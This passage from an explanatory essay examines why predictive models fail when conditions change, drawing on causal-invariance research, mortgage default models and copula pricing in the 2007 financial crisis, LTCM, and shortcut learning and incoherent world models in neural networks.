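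*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the results to hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose that within any town, each extra $1,000 borrowed raises the default rate by 0.2 percentage points. The average loan is $10,000 in a poor town, where 8% of borrowers default, and $20,000 in a prosperous town, where 4% default. A model fitted to the two towns' averages, with loan size as its only input, will predict fewer defaults on larger loans. Adding each town's new car sales as an input would help, because they indicate how prosperous the town is, even though they do not cause anyone to repay a loan.

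Choosing only causal inputs can improve a forecast when an intervention removes a misleading correlation. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated a study that predicts lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. They wrote the causal graph themselves, so they knew that lung volume was not a cause of the cancer. On data like the training data, models with all three inputs did best. In a simulated randomised trial, where lung volume no longer varied with smoking, models without lung volume did better.

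### When the outcome itself shifts

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry raised a different objection in the 1990s. They argued that after a location shift, a model with the right causes and coefficients can forecast worse than a rule that repeats the latest value.

For example, suppose unemployment in percent is

Y = 4 + X + e

where X is the effect of interest rates, which the forecaster knows in advance, and e is noise. X and e vary independently from year to year, with averages of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.25. One year the constant rises from 4 to 7 and stays there. The effect of interest rates does not change. The table gives the expected squared error of three forecasts.

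| Forecast | Before the shift | Year of the shift | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + X | 0.25 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| Same as last year | 2.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Last year plus the change in X | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Before the shift, the causal model's error is a tenth of the crude rule's. Afterwards, the causal model's forecasts are 3 points too low every year, while the crude rule recovers after one year because last year's figure then includes the shift. Peters and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because the shift alters the outcome's own equation.

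Causal knowledge remains useful in this example, because the best forecast after the shift starts from last year's figure and adds the known effect of interest rates. Clements and Hendry recommended this kind of adjustment, and the forecasters Lucas described did something similar when they corrected their intercepts. None of the three forecasts predicts the shift itself.

The crude rule's advantage also depends on the size and duration of the shift. If the constant had risen by less than 1.5, the causal model would still have had the lower error in later years. If it had risen by 3 for only one year, the crude rule would have been badly wrong twice, once when unemployment rose and again when it fell. Some real shifts last much longer. The Economist's *Why they crashed too* reports that Hendry and Grayham Mizon found at least four phases in British unemployment over 150 years. Unemployment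 fluctuated around a stable average of about 4% from 1860 to 1914, but mass unemployment followed between the wars, and a forecaster who kept predicting a return to 4% would have been wrong for a long time.

### How large a shift, and how many new cases

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles these results. It considers a forecaster who has plenty of old data and a few new cases with known outcomes, and who must decide which inputs to trust.

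In their example, a disease score Y is the sum of two causes and some noise. Each of two symptoms equals Y plus its own noise, and all the noise terms have a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes and one symptom rise by an amount t for reasons unrelated to the noise, and that symptom rises further because Y does. The other symptom still follows Y as before. The table shows the squared error of models fitted to the old population and tested on the new one.

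| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cause | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The model with all four inputs is the best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the model with only the two causes until t is about 2.4. For small shifts, these results match Nastl and Hardt's. For large shifts, the best model uses the causes and the stable symptom, so it helps to know which effects will stay reliable as well as which inputs are causes. An incomplete list of causes can be dangerous, since the model in the bottom row, which uses only one cause, has the largest error in every column. The method of Peters and colleagues would select that cause alone if the old data came from two populations that differed only in that cause.

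Kostin and colleagues then ask how many new cases a forecaster needs to choose between two such models. The answer depends on Δ, the difference between the models' errors in the new population. For linear regression, they prove that a number of new cases proportional to 1/Δ is enough to match the better model, provided that model's error is already close to the lowest achievable. For the top two rows of the table, Δ is 0.056 when t = 1, so 1/Δ is 18. When t = 3, Δ is 0.83 and 1/Δ is 1.2. These figures leave out an unknown constant, but they show that a large shift makes the choice much easier. The method also needs a minimum number of new cases, which grows with the number of inputs.

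They also prove that no method can reliably exploit the causal knowledge, even with unlimited old data, if the number of new cases is below a certain constant divided by Δ. For any method, there is some pair of populations in which it has a fixed chance of an error at least Δ/8 above the lowest achievable. But the loss from choosing the wrong model is only Δ, so when Δ is small the forecaster has little to gain from causal knowledge anyway.

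Medium shifts are the hardest to handle. In simulations with four new cases, Kostin and colleagues' procedure did worse than the best invariant model at these shifts, when the unreliable models were already inaccurate but there was too little new data to rule them out. With eight new cases, the gap was much smaller. If the outcome's own mechanism changes, every model fitted to the old data may be bad. The procedure therefore compares each model with a regression fitted to the new cases alone, and uses that regression if none of the old models comes close.

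### What differs in a crisis

A power company might predict electricity demand from temperature, which is a cause, and from road traffic, which only reflects how many people are at work. If a new toll cuts traffic without closing any workplaces, the company will do better with temperature alone, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem would suggest. If it uses the model in a neighbouring city with similar habits, it should probably keep both inputs, as in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. If several large factories close for good, demand will be lower at every temperature, so the company should start from last week's demand and adjust for the weather, as Clements and Hendry would advise.

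A crisis can combine all of these changes. Nastl and Hardt's results are weak evidence about crises, because their tasks mostly compare regions, social groups and institutions in ordinary conditions. Crises tend to bring larger shifts and few new cases, and causal knowledge is most valuable in those conditions, according to Kostin and colleagues' results. But it protects a forecast only if the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, and a crisis often changes that too. Inputs may also move to a range where the model approximates the mechanism badly, as they did for the lender that fitted a straight line to a curve. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the relation is a straight line.

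Forecasters also differ in how soon they can correct a mistake. Kostin and colleagues' method and Clements and Hendry's adjustments both need outcomes from the new regime. A power company can measure demand every hour and correct its forecasts within days. A mortgage lender may wait months or years to learn which new borrowers will default, and until then it must judge which mechanisms still hold.

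## Financial crises: mortgage, credit and trading models

Mortgage lending offers the best evidence on how models fail in a crisis, because researchers have records of millions of loans made before, during and after the collapse of 2007. A typical default model estimates the chance that a borrower will stop paying within two years, using what the lender knew when it made the loan. The main inputs are the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan divided by the value of the house). Whitmore notes in *Anticipating market model failure* that models used to rate mortgage securities predicted relative default rates well for decades before they failed in the late 2000s.

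### Lenders who stopped asking

Subprime loans go to borrowers with weak credit records. In 1997 lenders turned about 30% of new subprime loans into securities and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. By 2006 the share was almost 85%. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig argue that this increase changed what a given credit score implied about a borrower.

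1. A lender can see a credit score for almost nothing. It can also pay a loan officer to learn things that are hard to document, such as whether the borrower's job is at risk.
2. A lender that keeps the loan will bear any loss, so it pays for this extra information when the score leaves room for doubt.
3. An investor who buys the loan can check the score but not what the officer learned, so the price depends only on the score and other reported facts.
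4. A lender that plans to sell the loan gets the same price with or without the extra information, and stops collecting it.

The Lucas critique applies to lenders. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio, and 10 of them would default. If a loan officer identifies and rejects 8 of the 10, the lender makes 92 loans and 2 of them default, a rate of 2.2%. If the lender stops interviewing applicants, it makes all 100 loans and 10% default. A model fitted to the earlier loans will still predict 2.2%, because the applicants' scores and loan-to-value ratios are the same as before.

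Interest rates on these loans changed as this account predicts. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Lenders also began to charge more similar rates to borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where extra information matters most. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

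Rajan and colleagues tested the effect on forecasts by fitting a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to loans made from 1997 to 2000. The model predicted too few defaults for every later year. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, and the average prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low. For loans made in 2006, the gap was 25.5 points. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the gap to 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 points for 2006.

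The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 they were also larger for borrowers who had not fully documented their income and assets. (In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its own model's predicted defaults on undocumented loans by about 60%.)

A placebo test checks whether an effect also appears where the theory says it should not. For their placebo test, Rajan and colleagues used only earlier loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low. The average error was close to zero. For fully documented loans made in 2000, the average error was 1.8 points, which is small but statistically significant.

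Falling house prices explain only part of the model's errors. They cannot account for the errors on loans made from 2001 to 2004, because national prices were still rising over the two years after each loan. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so 59% and 40% of it remained.

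Missing interviews may not explain all of the remaining half. The model was fitted mostly to years when house prices rose, so it may have underestimated the effect of a fall. Rajan and colleagues also had no data on how much each lender securitised. They compared years, so anything else that made borrowers riskier after 2000 would produce similar errors.

### The same failure after securitisation collapsed

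In 2006, about 42% of new first mortgages went into private securities, which are issued without the backing of a government-linked agency. That market collapsed around 2008, and its share was 2% in 2019. If private securitisation were the main reason that default models fail, the models should have become reliable after the collapse.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied loans made from 2004 to 2016, including many that lenders kept or sold to government-linked agencies. They fitted a model to the loans of each year and used it to predict defaults for every year, which gave 169 combinations. Their measure of error is

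100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

A value of −50 means the model predicted half as many defaults as occurred. The paper shows the results as heat maps, with one coloured cell for each combination. The table gives some of the values for a logistic regression on loans used to buy a house.

| Fitted to loans of | Tested on loans of | Actual default rate in test year | Error |
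|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 11.8% | −37% |
| 2007 | 2006 | 8.6% | +47% |
| 2007 | 2008 | 8.4% | +12% |
| 2007 | 2015 | 1.4% | +363% |
| 2015 | 2007 | 11.8% | −85% |
| 2012 | 2013 | 1.8% | +5% |
| 2012 | 2016 | 1.8% | −20% |

A one-year gap caused a large error when conditions were changing quickly, but the 2012 model stayed fairly accurate for four years in a steadier market.

Kiefer and Mayock also built "perfect foresight" models, which used the actual changes in local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. For a model fitted to 2006 and tested on 2007, this reduced the error from −37% to −12% on purchase loans and from −52% to −32% on loans that refinanced an existing mortgage. Even with perfect foresight, a model fitted to purchase loans from 2009 predicted 42% too many defaults in 2015.

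These later failures show that default models can break down without much private securitisation, though securitisation may still have done harm before 2007. The model from 2009 also made the opposite error, predicting too many defaults. If lenders became more careful about unreported risks after the crisis, that would have caused this kind of error, so a change in lenders' behaviour could still be part of the explanation.

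Kiefer and Mayock then tried a random forest of 2,000 trees, in case the logistic regression was too rigid to represent more complicated relations between the inputs. The forest usually did worse than the logistic regression, even with perfect foresight.

Part of the forest's error may come from how the researchers counted its predicted defaults. Defaults are rare, so they trained each tree on a sample in which half of the loans had defaulted. They then classified a loan as a default if more than 70% of the trees voted for it, a threshold they had chosen using loans from 2004. For the logistic regression, they added up the predicted probabilities, which automatically sum to the actual number of defaults in the training year. The forest's count need not match, so a poor threshold could make its total badly wrong even if it ranked the borrowers well.

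### Why the loan-to-value ratio changed its meaning

The theories of default that Kiefer and Mayock discuss suggest how a model can fail even if borrowers behave as before. In one of them, borrowers default when they suffer a financial shock and also owe more than their house is worth. Suppose some borrowers owe $80,000 and others $95,000, all on houses worth $100,000, and 10% of each group lose their income. If prices rise by 10%, everyone can repay by selling, so nobody defaults. If prices fall by 10%, the houses are worth $90,000, so 10% of the borrowers with the larger loan default and none of those with the smaller loan do.

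The loan-to-value ratio would have no estimated effect on default in a model fitted while house prices were rising, but a large one in a model fitted while they were falling. The mechanism of default is the same in both periods. The ratio is a proxy for later negative equity, and the relationship between the two depends on house prices.

Among purchase loans made in 2007, borrowers with almost no down payment were estimated to be about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of their house's value. For loans made in 2016, the estimated difference was 0.9 points.

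Loan records do not show what happened to each household's finances, so Kiefer and Mayock used a survey that has followed American families since 1968. Around 2000, households with a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher were about 1 percentage point more likely to have negative equity two years later. In 2009, the difference was 5.3 points. By contrast, a household's ratio of mortgage payments to income predicted its later ratio about equally well throughout. A lender could therefore rely more on some inputs than others, though a stable payment ratio would not reveal a coming fall in house prices.

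Kiefer and Mayock fitted models to a mixture of good and bad years, using every year except the one they wanted to predict. For purchase loans made in 2007, the logistic regression with perfect foresight missed the number of defaults by only 3.6%. The random forest predicted 216% too many. Without foresight, the logistic regression still predicted 55% too few, not much better than the average of 61% too few for models fitted to single years. The mixture of years made it possible to estimate how defaults respond to house prices, but not to predict the prices themselves.

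Even the regression with foresight overpredicted defaults on refinancing loans, by 303% for loans from 2014 and 563% for those from 2015. The models also had an unrealistic advantage, because a lender in 2007 could not have trained on loans made in later years.

### A scenario with a 5% probability

Many analysts knew what falling house prices would do to mortgage defaults. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separate the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

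growth in foreclosures = sensitivity to house prices × change in house prices

"Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis" (Gerardi et al., 2008) examines whether investors misjudged the chance that house prices would fall or the effect a fall would have on foreclosures. It fits a default model of a kind common in the industry to data up to the end of 2004, then runs the model on the house prices that followed. The model forecast a large increase in foreclosures from 2007, even though nearly all the subprime loans in the data dated from 1998 to 2004, when prices had not fallen.

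The size of the predicted rise in foreclosures depended on which records a model was fitted to. The industry's standard data treated each loan separately, so a borrower who refinanced twice and then defaulted appeared as two successes and one failure. Records from Massachusetts followed each homeowner from purchase to sale or foreclosure and covered an earlier fall in house prices. Models fitted to those records predicted a larger rise in foreclosures, but lenders apparently made little use of them.

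Gerardi and colleagues then read what analysts had written at the time. In August 2005 a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17% of its value in a "meltdown" in house prices. Market prices later implied a loss of 18.3%. But the bank gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%. Econlib (2013) quotes a later paper that discusses a Lehman Brothers report with nearly the same figures. In that account, the meltdown meant house prices falling 5% a year in the near term, and the loss would be 11.1% if prices merely stopped rising.

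A 17% loss with a probability of 5% adds 0.85 percentage points to the expected loss. With a probability of 50%, it would have added 8.5 points, and investors would probably have demanded much higher returns or avoided the loans. The estimate of what would happen in a crisis was good, but the estimate of the crisis's probability proved disastrous. Records from years without a national fall in prices were little help in estimating that probability. Löffler (2009) also does not blame standard risk models for banks' surprise at the housing crash. In Löffler's view, risk managers seem either not to have used the tools they had or to have been overruled by senior managers.

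Gerardi and colleagues disagree with Rajan and colleagues about securitisation. They found that loans made in 2005 and 2006 were riskier than earlier ones, but not by enough to explain the rise in defaults, and that most of the uncertainty about losses came from house prices. But their models often predicted too few defaults. They accept that lending standards may have worsened in ways the data did not record, or that their models may have misjudged how sharply defaults rise as prices fall. No research at the time had distinguished between these possibilities. House prices therefore explain much of the failure, and an unrecorded decline in borrower quality may explain some of the rest.

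### The Gaussian copula

Banks combined thousands of mortgages into pools and sold claims on them, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. If the lower tranches of a $100 million pool absorb the first $15 million of losses, the senior tranche loses nothing until losses exceed that amount, so it can be much safer than the average loan. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of such tranches, backed by loans, bonds or tranches from other pools.

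To rate a senior tranche, an agency has to estimate the chance that a large share of the loans will default together. A copula is a formula that combines the separate probabilities of several events into a joint probability. In 2000 David Li, who then worked in finance, proposed using the Gaussian copula for defaults, and it became the standard tool for CDOs. In a common version, each loan has a hidden score:

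score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × e

M is the state of the economy, which all the loans share, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the probability of default is p. ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two loans. If ρ is 0, defaults are independent, and if ρ is 1, similar loans all default together or not at all.

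In a very large pool of similar loans, individual luck averages out, so the share that defaults depends only on M. The chance that this share exceeds some level k is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(k)) / √ρ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, the senior tranche above loses money when more than 30% of the loans default, so k is 0.3.

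| Default probability p | Correlation ρ | Average loss on the pool | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.014% |
| 6% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 5% | 6.2% |

If the default probability p is one percentage point higher than estimated, the risk to the senior tranche roughly triples. Raising the correlation ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 leaves the average loss on the pool unchanged but makes a senior loss almost 100 times as likely. If both inputs are wrong by these amounts, a tranche that seemed to have about one chance in 7,000 of a loss has one in 16.

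*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) identifies this amplification as a central weakness of the market. It argues that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation.

Building CDOs from the tranches of other pools could make the errors larger. Suppose ten middle tranches each have a 9% chance of suffering a loss, and a new senior tranche loses money only if at least five of them do. If the ten are independent, the chance of a loss to the senior tranche is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on national house prices and suffer losses together, it is 9%, the same as for each middle tranche, so combining them gives the senior investor no protection.

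There was evidence before the crisis that standard methods underestimated joint defaults. In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2008) studied 2,793 American companies from 1979 to 2004. Conventional models assumed that defaults cluster only because companies share measurable risks, such as changes in interest rates. Duffie and colleagues added a hidden factor that raises or lowers the default risk of all companies over time. Without this factor, a model could underestimate extreme portfolio losses by a factor of about ten.

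Duffie and colleagues checked their model against the 1,813 companies in their data that were active at the start of 1998, of which 195 defaulted over the next five years. Under the model with the hidden factor, there was a 5% chance of more than 216 defaults, so 195 was a bad but plausible outcome. Under a model without the factor, 195 defaults would have been practically impossible. The researchers suggest that the quality of borrowers' documents could have been a similar hidden factor in subprime lending, since it could worsen across a whole pool of loans at once.

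A mathematical limitation of the Gaussian copula is that, for any ρ below 1, it makes simultaneous defaults increasingly rare, relative to single ones, as the events become more extreme. But the formula gives a 6.2% chance of a senior loss with the inputs in the last row of the table. The inputs were probably at least as much to blame as the formula, and in years without a national housing crash it was easy to choose values that were too low.

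Incentives made such errors more damaging. The banks that issued the securities paid the agencies for their ratings, and they could learn roughly what a high rating required. A bank could then make the senior tranche as large as the model allowed and fill the pool with loans that were riskier than the model estimated. Even a model that was right about the average pool could have underestimated the risk of the pools that banks chose to build.

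### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy clients. The bond trader John Meriwether founded it in 1994, and its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. It looked for similar assets with slightly different prices. For example, the newest 30-year US government bond usually costs a little more than one issued some months earlier, because it is easier to trade. The fund could buy the older bond, borrow and sell the newer one, and wait for the price gap to close.

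These gaps were so small that LTCM had to borrow heavily to make large profits from them. It earned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and $129 billion of assets. A 3.6% fall in the value of the assets, without any offsetting gain, would have wiped out the capital.

In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on part of its debt. Investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, which widened the price gaps between those assets and others. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost 44% of its capital that month. In September a group of 14 banks, brought together by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put in about $3.6 billion and took control of the fund.

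LTCM held many different trades, which should have limited its risk. Suppose a fund has 20 trades, and the daily profit on each has a standard deviation of $10 million. If the correlation between any two trades is ρ, the standard deviation of the total, in millions of dollars, is

10 × √(20 + 380 × ρ)

The fund's risk is $45 million if the correlation ρ is 0, $76 million if it is 0.1, and $169 million if it is 0.7. A rise from 0 to 0.7 would nearly quadruple the risk, even if no single trade became more volatile.

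The trades had little in common economically, but many of the same traders held them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed people involved, argued that LTCM's success had led other traders to copy it. When some of them had to sell, their sales widened the gaps on unrelated trades in several countries at once. Correlations measured in earlier years, when fewer traders held these positions, would not have revealed this risk.

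The banks that took over LTCM had recovered their money with a small profit by early 2000, which means that many of the price gaps LTCM had bet on eventually closed. This suggests that the fund was often right about where prices would end up but had borrowed too much to survive until then. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rescue prevented a forced sale that might have kept the gaps open for longer.

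### When many funds hold the same positions

Borrowing can turn a small loss into large forced sales. Suppose a fund has $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, and its lenders limit its assets to 25 times its capital. If prices fall by 0.1%, the fund loses $0.1 billion, which leaves it with $99.9 billion of assets and $3.9 billion of capital. It may now hold only $97.5 billion of assets, so it must sell $2.4 billion, which is 24 times its loss.

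Suppose these sales push prices down by another 0.01%. That causes a further loss and further sales, each a tenth as large as in the round before. The total fall is 0.1% × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + ...), or about 0.11%, and the fund survives easily.

If n identical funds hold the same assets, they all have to sell at once, and each round of sales causes a price fall n/10 times as large as the one before.

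| Funds with the same positions | Total fall in price | Approximate loss of capital at each fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 9 | 1% | 25% |

With ten funds, the rounds of sales do not shrink, and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or lenders relax the limit. The shock and each fund's borrowing are the same in every row. A fund that knew only its own positions could not tell which row applied to it, and data from the years when it traded alone would support the first row.

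Something like this probably happened to quantitative share-trading funds in August 2007. Many of these funds used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short, so that market-wide movements would have little effect on them. From Tuesday 7 to Thursday 9 August, several reported large losses. Much of the loss reversed on Friday.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They did not have the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than the market the day before and sells those that did better, in proportion to the difference. If the market rises by 1%, share A rises by 3% and share C falls by 1%, the next day the strategy sells A and buys an equal amount of C.

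The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. A fund with positions four times as large as those in the simulation would have lost about 27% of its capital in three days. It would have recovered nearly all of that on Friday if it had kept its positions, but would have ended the week down about 15% if it had sold half of them on Thursday evening.

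Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, and some of those then had to sell too. The quick recovery supports this account, because price moves caused by bad news about the companies would not usually have reversed within days. But Khandani and Lo inferred it from a simulated strategy and could not identify the first seller.

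Competition had also reduced the strategy's average daily return, which fell in the simulation from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Funds had to borrow more to keep their returns high, so as more funds entered the trade, each became less able to survive a loss. A backtest would not show this danger, because it assumes that orders from the trader and any imitators have no effect on prices.

### The six premises in each case

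The common explanation for such failures fits some of these cases much better than others.

| Premise | Mortgage default models | Gaussian copula | LTCM | August 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model reproduced the associations of its period | Yes | Yes, through its inputs | Partly | Partly |
| 2. The data fitted several causal structures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A regime change altered the associations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly |
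| 4. Predictions failed and past accuracy gave no warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The parameters did not show what to repair | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No |
| 6. More parameters made matters worse | Little evidence | No | No evidence | No |

The first premise applies only partly to the trading funds because they did not choose their trades by fit alone. LTCM's partners had economic reasons to expect price gaps to close. The simulated share strategy also has a plausible rationale, since it buys from people in a hurry to sell and can earn a profit for doing so.

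The mortgage data illustrate the second premise. Loans made before 2001 could not show whether all borrowers with a certain score were safe or only those a loan officer had also approved. The trading funds could not tell from prices alone whether two trades moved separately because they had nothing in common or because the same owner had not yet needed to sell both.

The third premise is true but can wrongly suggest that each change came from outside. Lenders changed what credit scores meant by selling their loans, and funds made their trades riskier by copying one another. No single lender controlled house prices, though easy credit may have helped push them up.

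Good past forecasts gave little warning, but other evidence did. The 2005 bank report described the losses from a housing crash almost exactly, and older records from Massachusetts included a fall in prices. The share strategy's declining profits were a sign of crowding. People had some of this information but gave it too little weight, and a different fitting method would not have changed that.

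The evidence for the fifth premise is mixed. The correlation ρ and the coefficient on the loan-to-value ratio both have a clear meaning, which made it possible to ask the right question about them, but their values were still wrong for the conditions that followed.

The sixth premise has the least support. The Gaussian copula has two parameters in a uniform pool, and the simulated share-trading strategy has no coefficients to fit. The random forest did worse than the logistic regression on mortgages, but the rule for counting its predictions may partly explain the difference.

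Leverage and incentives caused much of the damage blamed on models. The share strategy lost less than 7% in its worst three days, which would have been a minor setback for a fund that had not borrowed. Lenders and banks that sold their loans also had less reason to correct an optimistic forecast, because investors would bear most of the losses if it was wrong.

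## Out-of-distribution failure in machine learning

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights in those calculations to reduce prediction error. Like a mortgage model, a network can predict well on data held out from training and then fail when conditions change. Researchers can study this failure more closely in machine learning than in finance because they can often build the system that generates the data, change it and repeat the test.

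### Shortcuts and ties

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to stand, and the machine prints the word "portable" on each image. Half the patients in the hospital's records have pneumonia. The word appears on 95% of their images and 5% of the others, so a rule that looks only for the word is right 95% of the time. A rule that looks for fluid in the lungs is right 90% of the time. Training will favor the first rule, and tests on held-out images from the same hospital will seem to confirm the choice. In a second hospital, where half the patients also have pneumonia but everyone is X-rayed with a portable machine, the first rule would diagnose pneumonia in every patient and be right only half the time, while the second would still be right 90% of the time.

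*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Lukas gives examples from the pandemic, when networks meant to detect COVID-19 in X-rays relied on hospital tags, markers of the patient's position and the word "portable".

If both rules are right 95% of the time, training error gives no reason to prefer either, so which one the model learns may depend on chance, such as the random starting values of its weights. In another paper from 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for cases where the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained groups of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Networks that graded photographs of the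 eye for diabetic damage performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their results varied much more on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

A few images from the second hospital could settle a tie between the trained networks, because some would do well on those images. The images would help less with a strong shortcut, since every network might have learned to rely on the word.

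Researchers have proposed many training methods that look for relations shared by several domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training, although averaging several networks has helped substantially. The paper proves that a model which is optimal in every training domain will also work in new ones if the training domains together contain every combination of causal and misleading features. In the X-ray example, the training data would need to include healthy lungs with the word and diseased lungs without it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data from each domain and misleading features that add no information once the causal ones are known. With data from only a few hospitals, nobody can check whether every combination is present.

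Recording more about each patient may not help. McCormick argues that data with many inputs cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Incompatible models can agree almost perfectly on those combinations and disagree sharply on the rest.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that gives good directions has learned the street map. Using records of taxi rides in Manhattan and a map with 4,580 intersections, they trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next step of a route. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a compass direction for every step between them.

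The researchers built three sets of training routes. The first contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, much as traffic might. The third contained 91 million random walks through the city. The test routes joined pairs of places that had not appeared together in training.

All three models did well on the usual measures. Almost 100% of their predicted next steps were legal, and 96–99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

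However, a model's ability to produce legal next steps is weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that chose columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The model trained on shortest routes passed 10% of the time, and the one trained on random walks passed 50% of the time. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with errors added at the model's error rate produced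 a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the false streets.

Finally, they forced detours by replacing the model's choice at each step, with a fixed probability, with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
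|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A shortest route contains no wrong turns, so a detour put the first model in a situation that its training data never covered. Random walks contain many such situations. Model size does not explain the difference, because the second and third models both had 1.5 billion parameters. The second model did slightly worse than the first, despite having about 14 times as much training data.

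A model with a wrong map does not always fail when conditions change. The random-walk model's map was full of impossible streets, yet the model coped with a detour at every second step. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, under which an agent must have a causal model only if it can handle a much wider range of changes.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

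F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts the planet will stay at its last position.

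The researchers then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small new dataset, to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented forces should need few examples. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that matched its output. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

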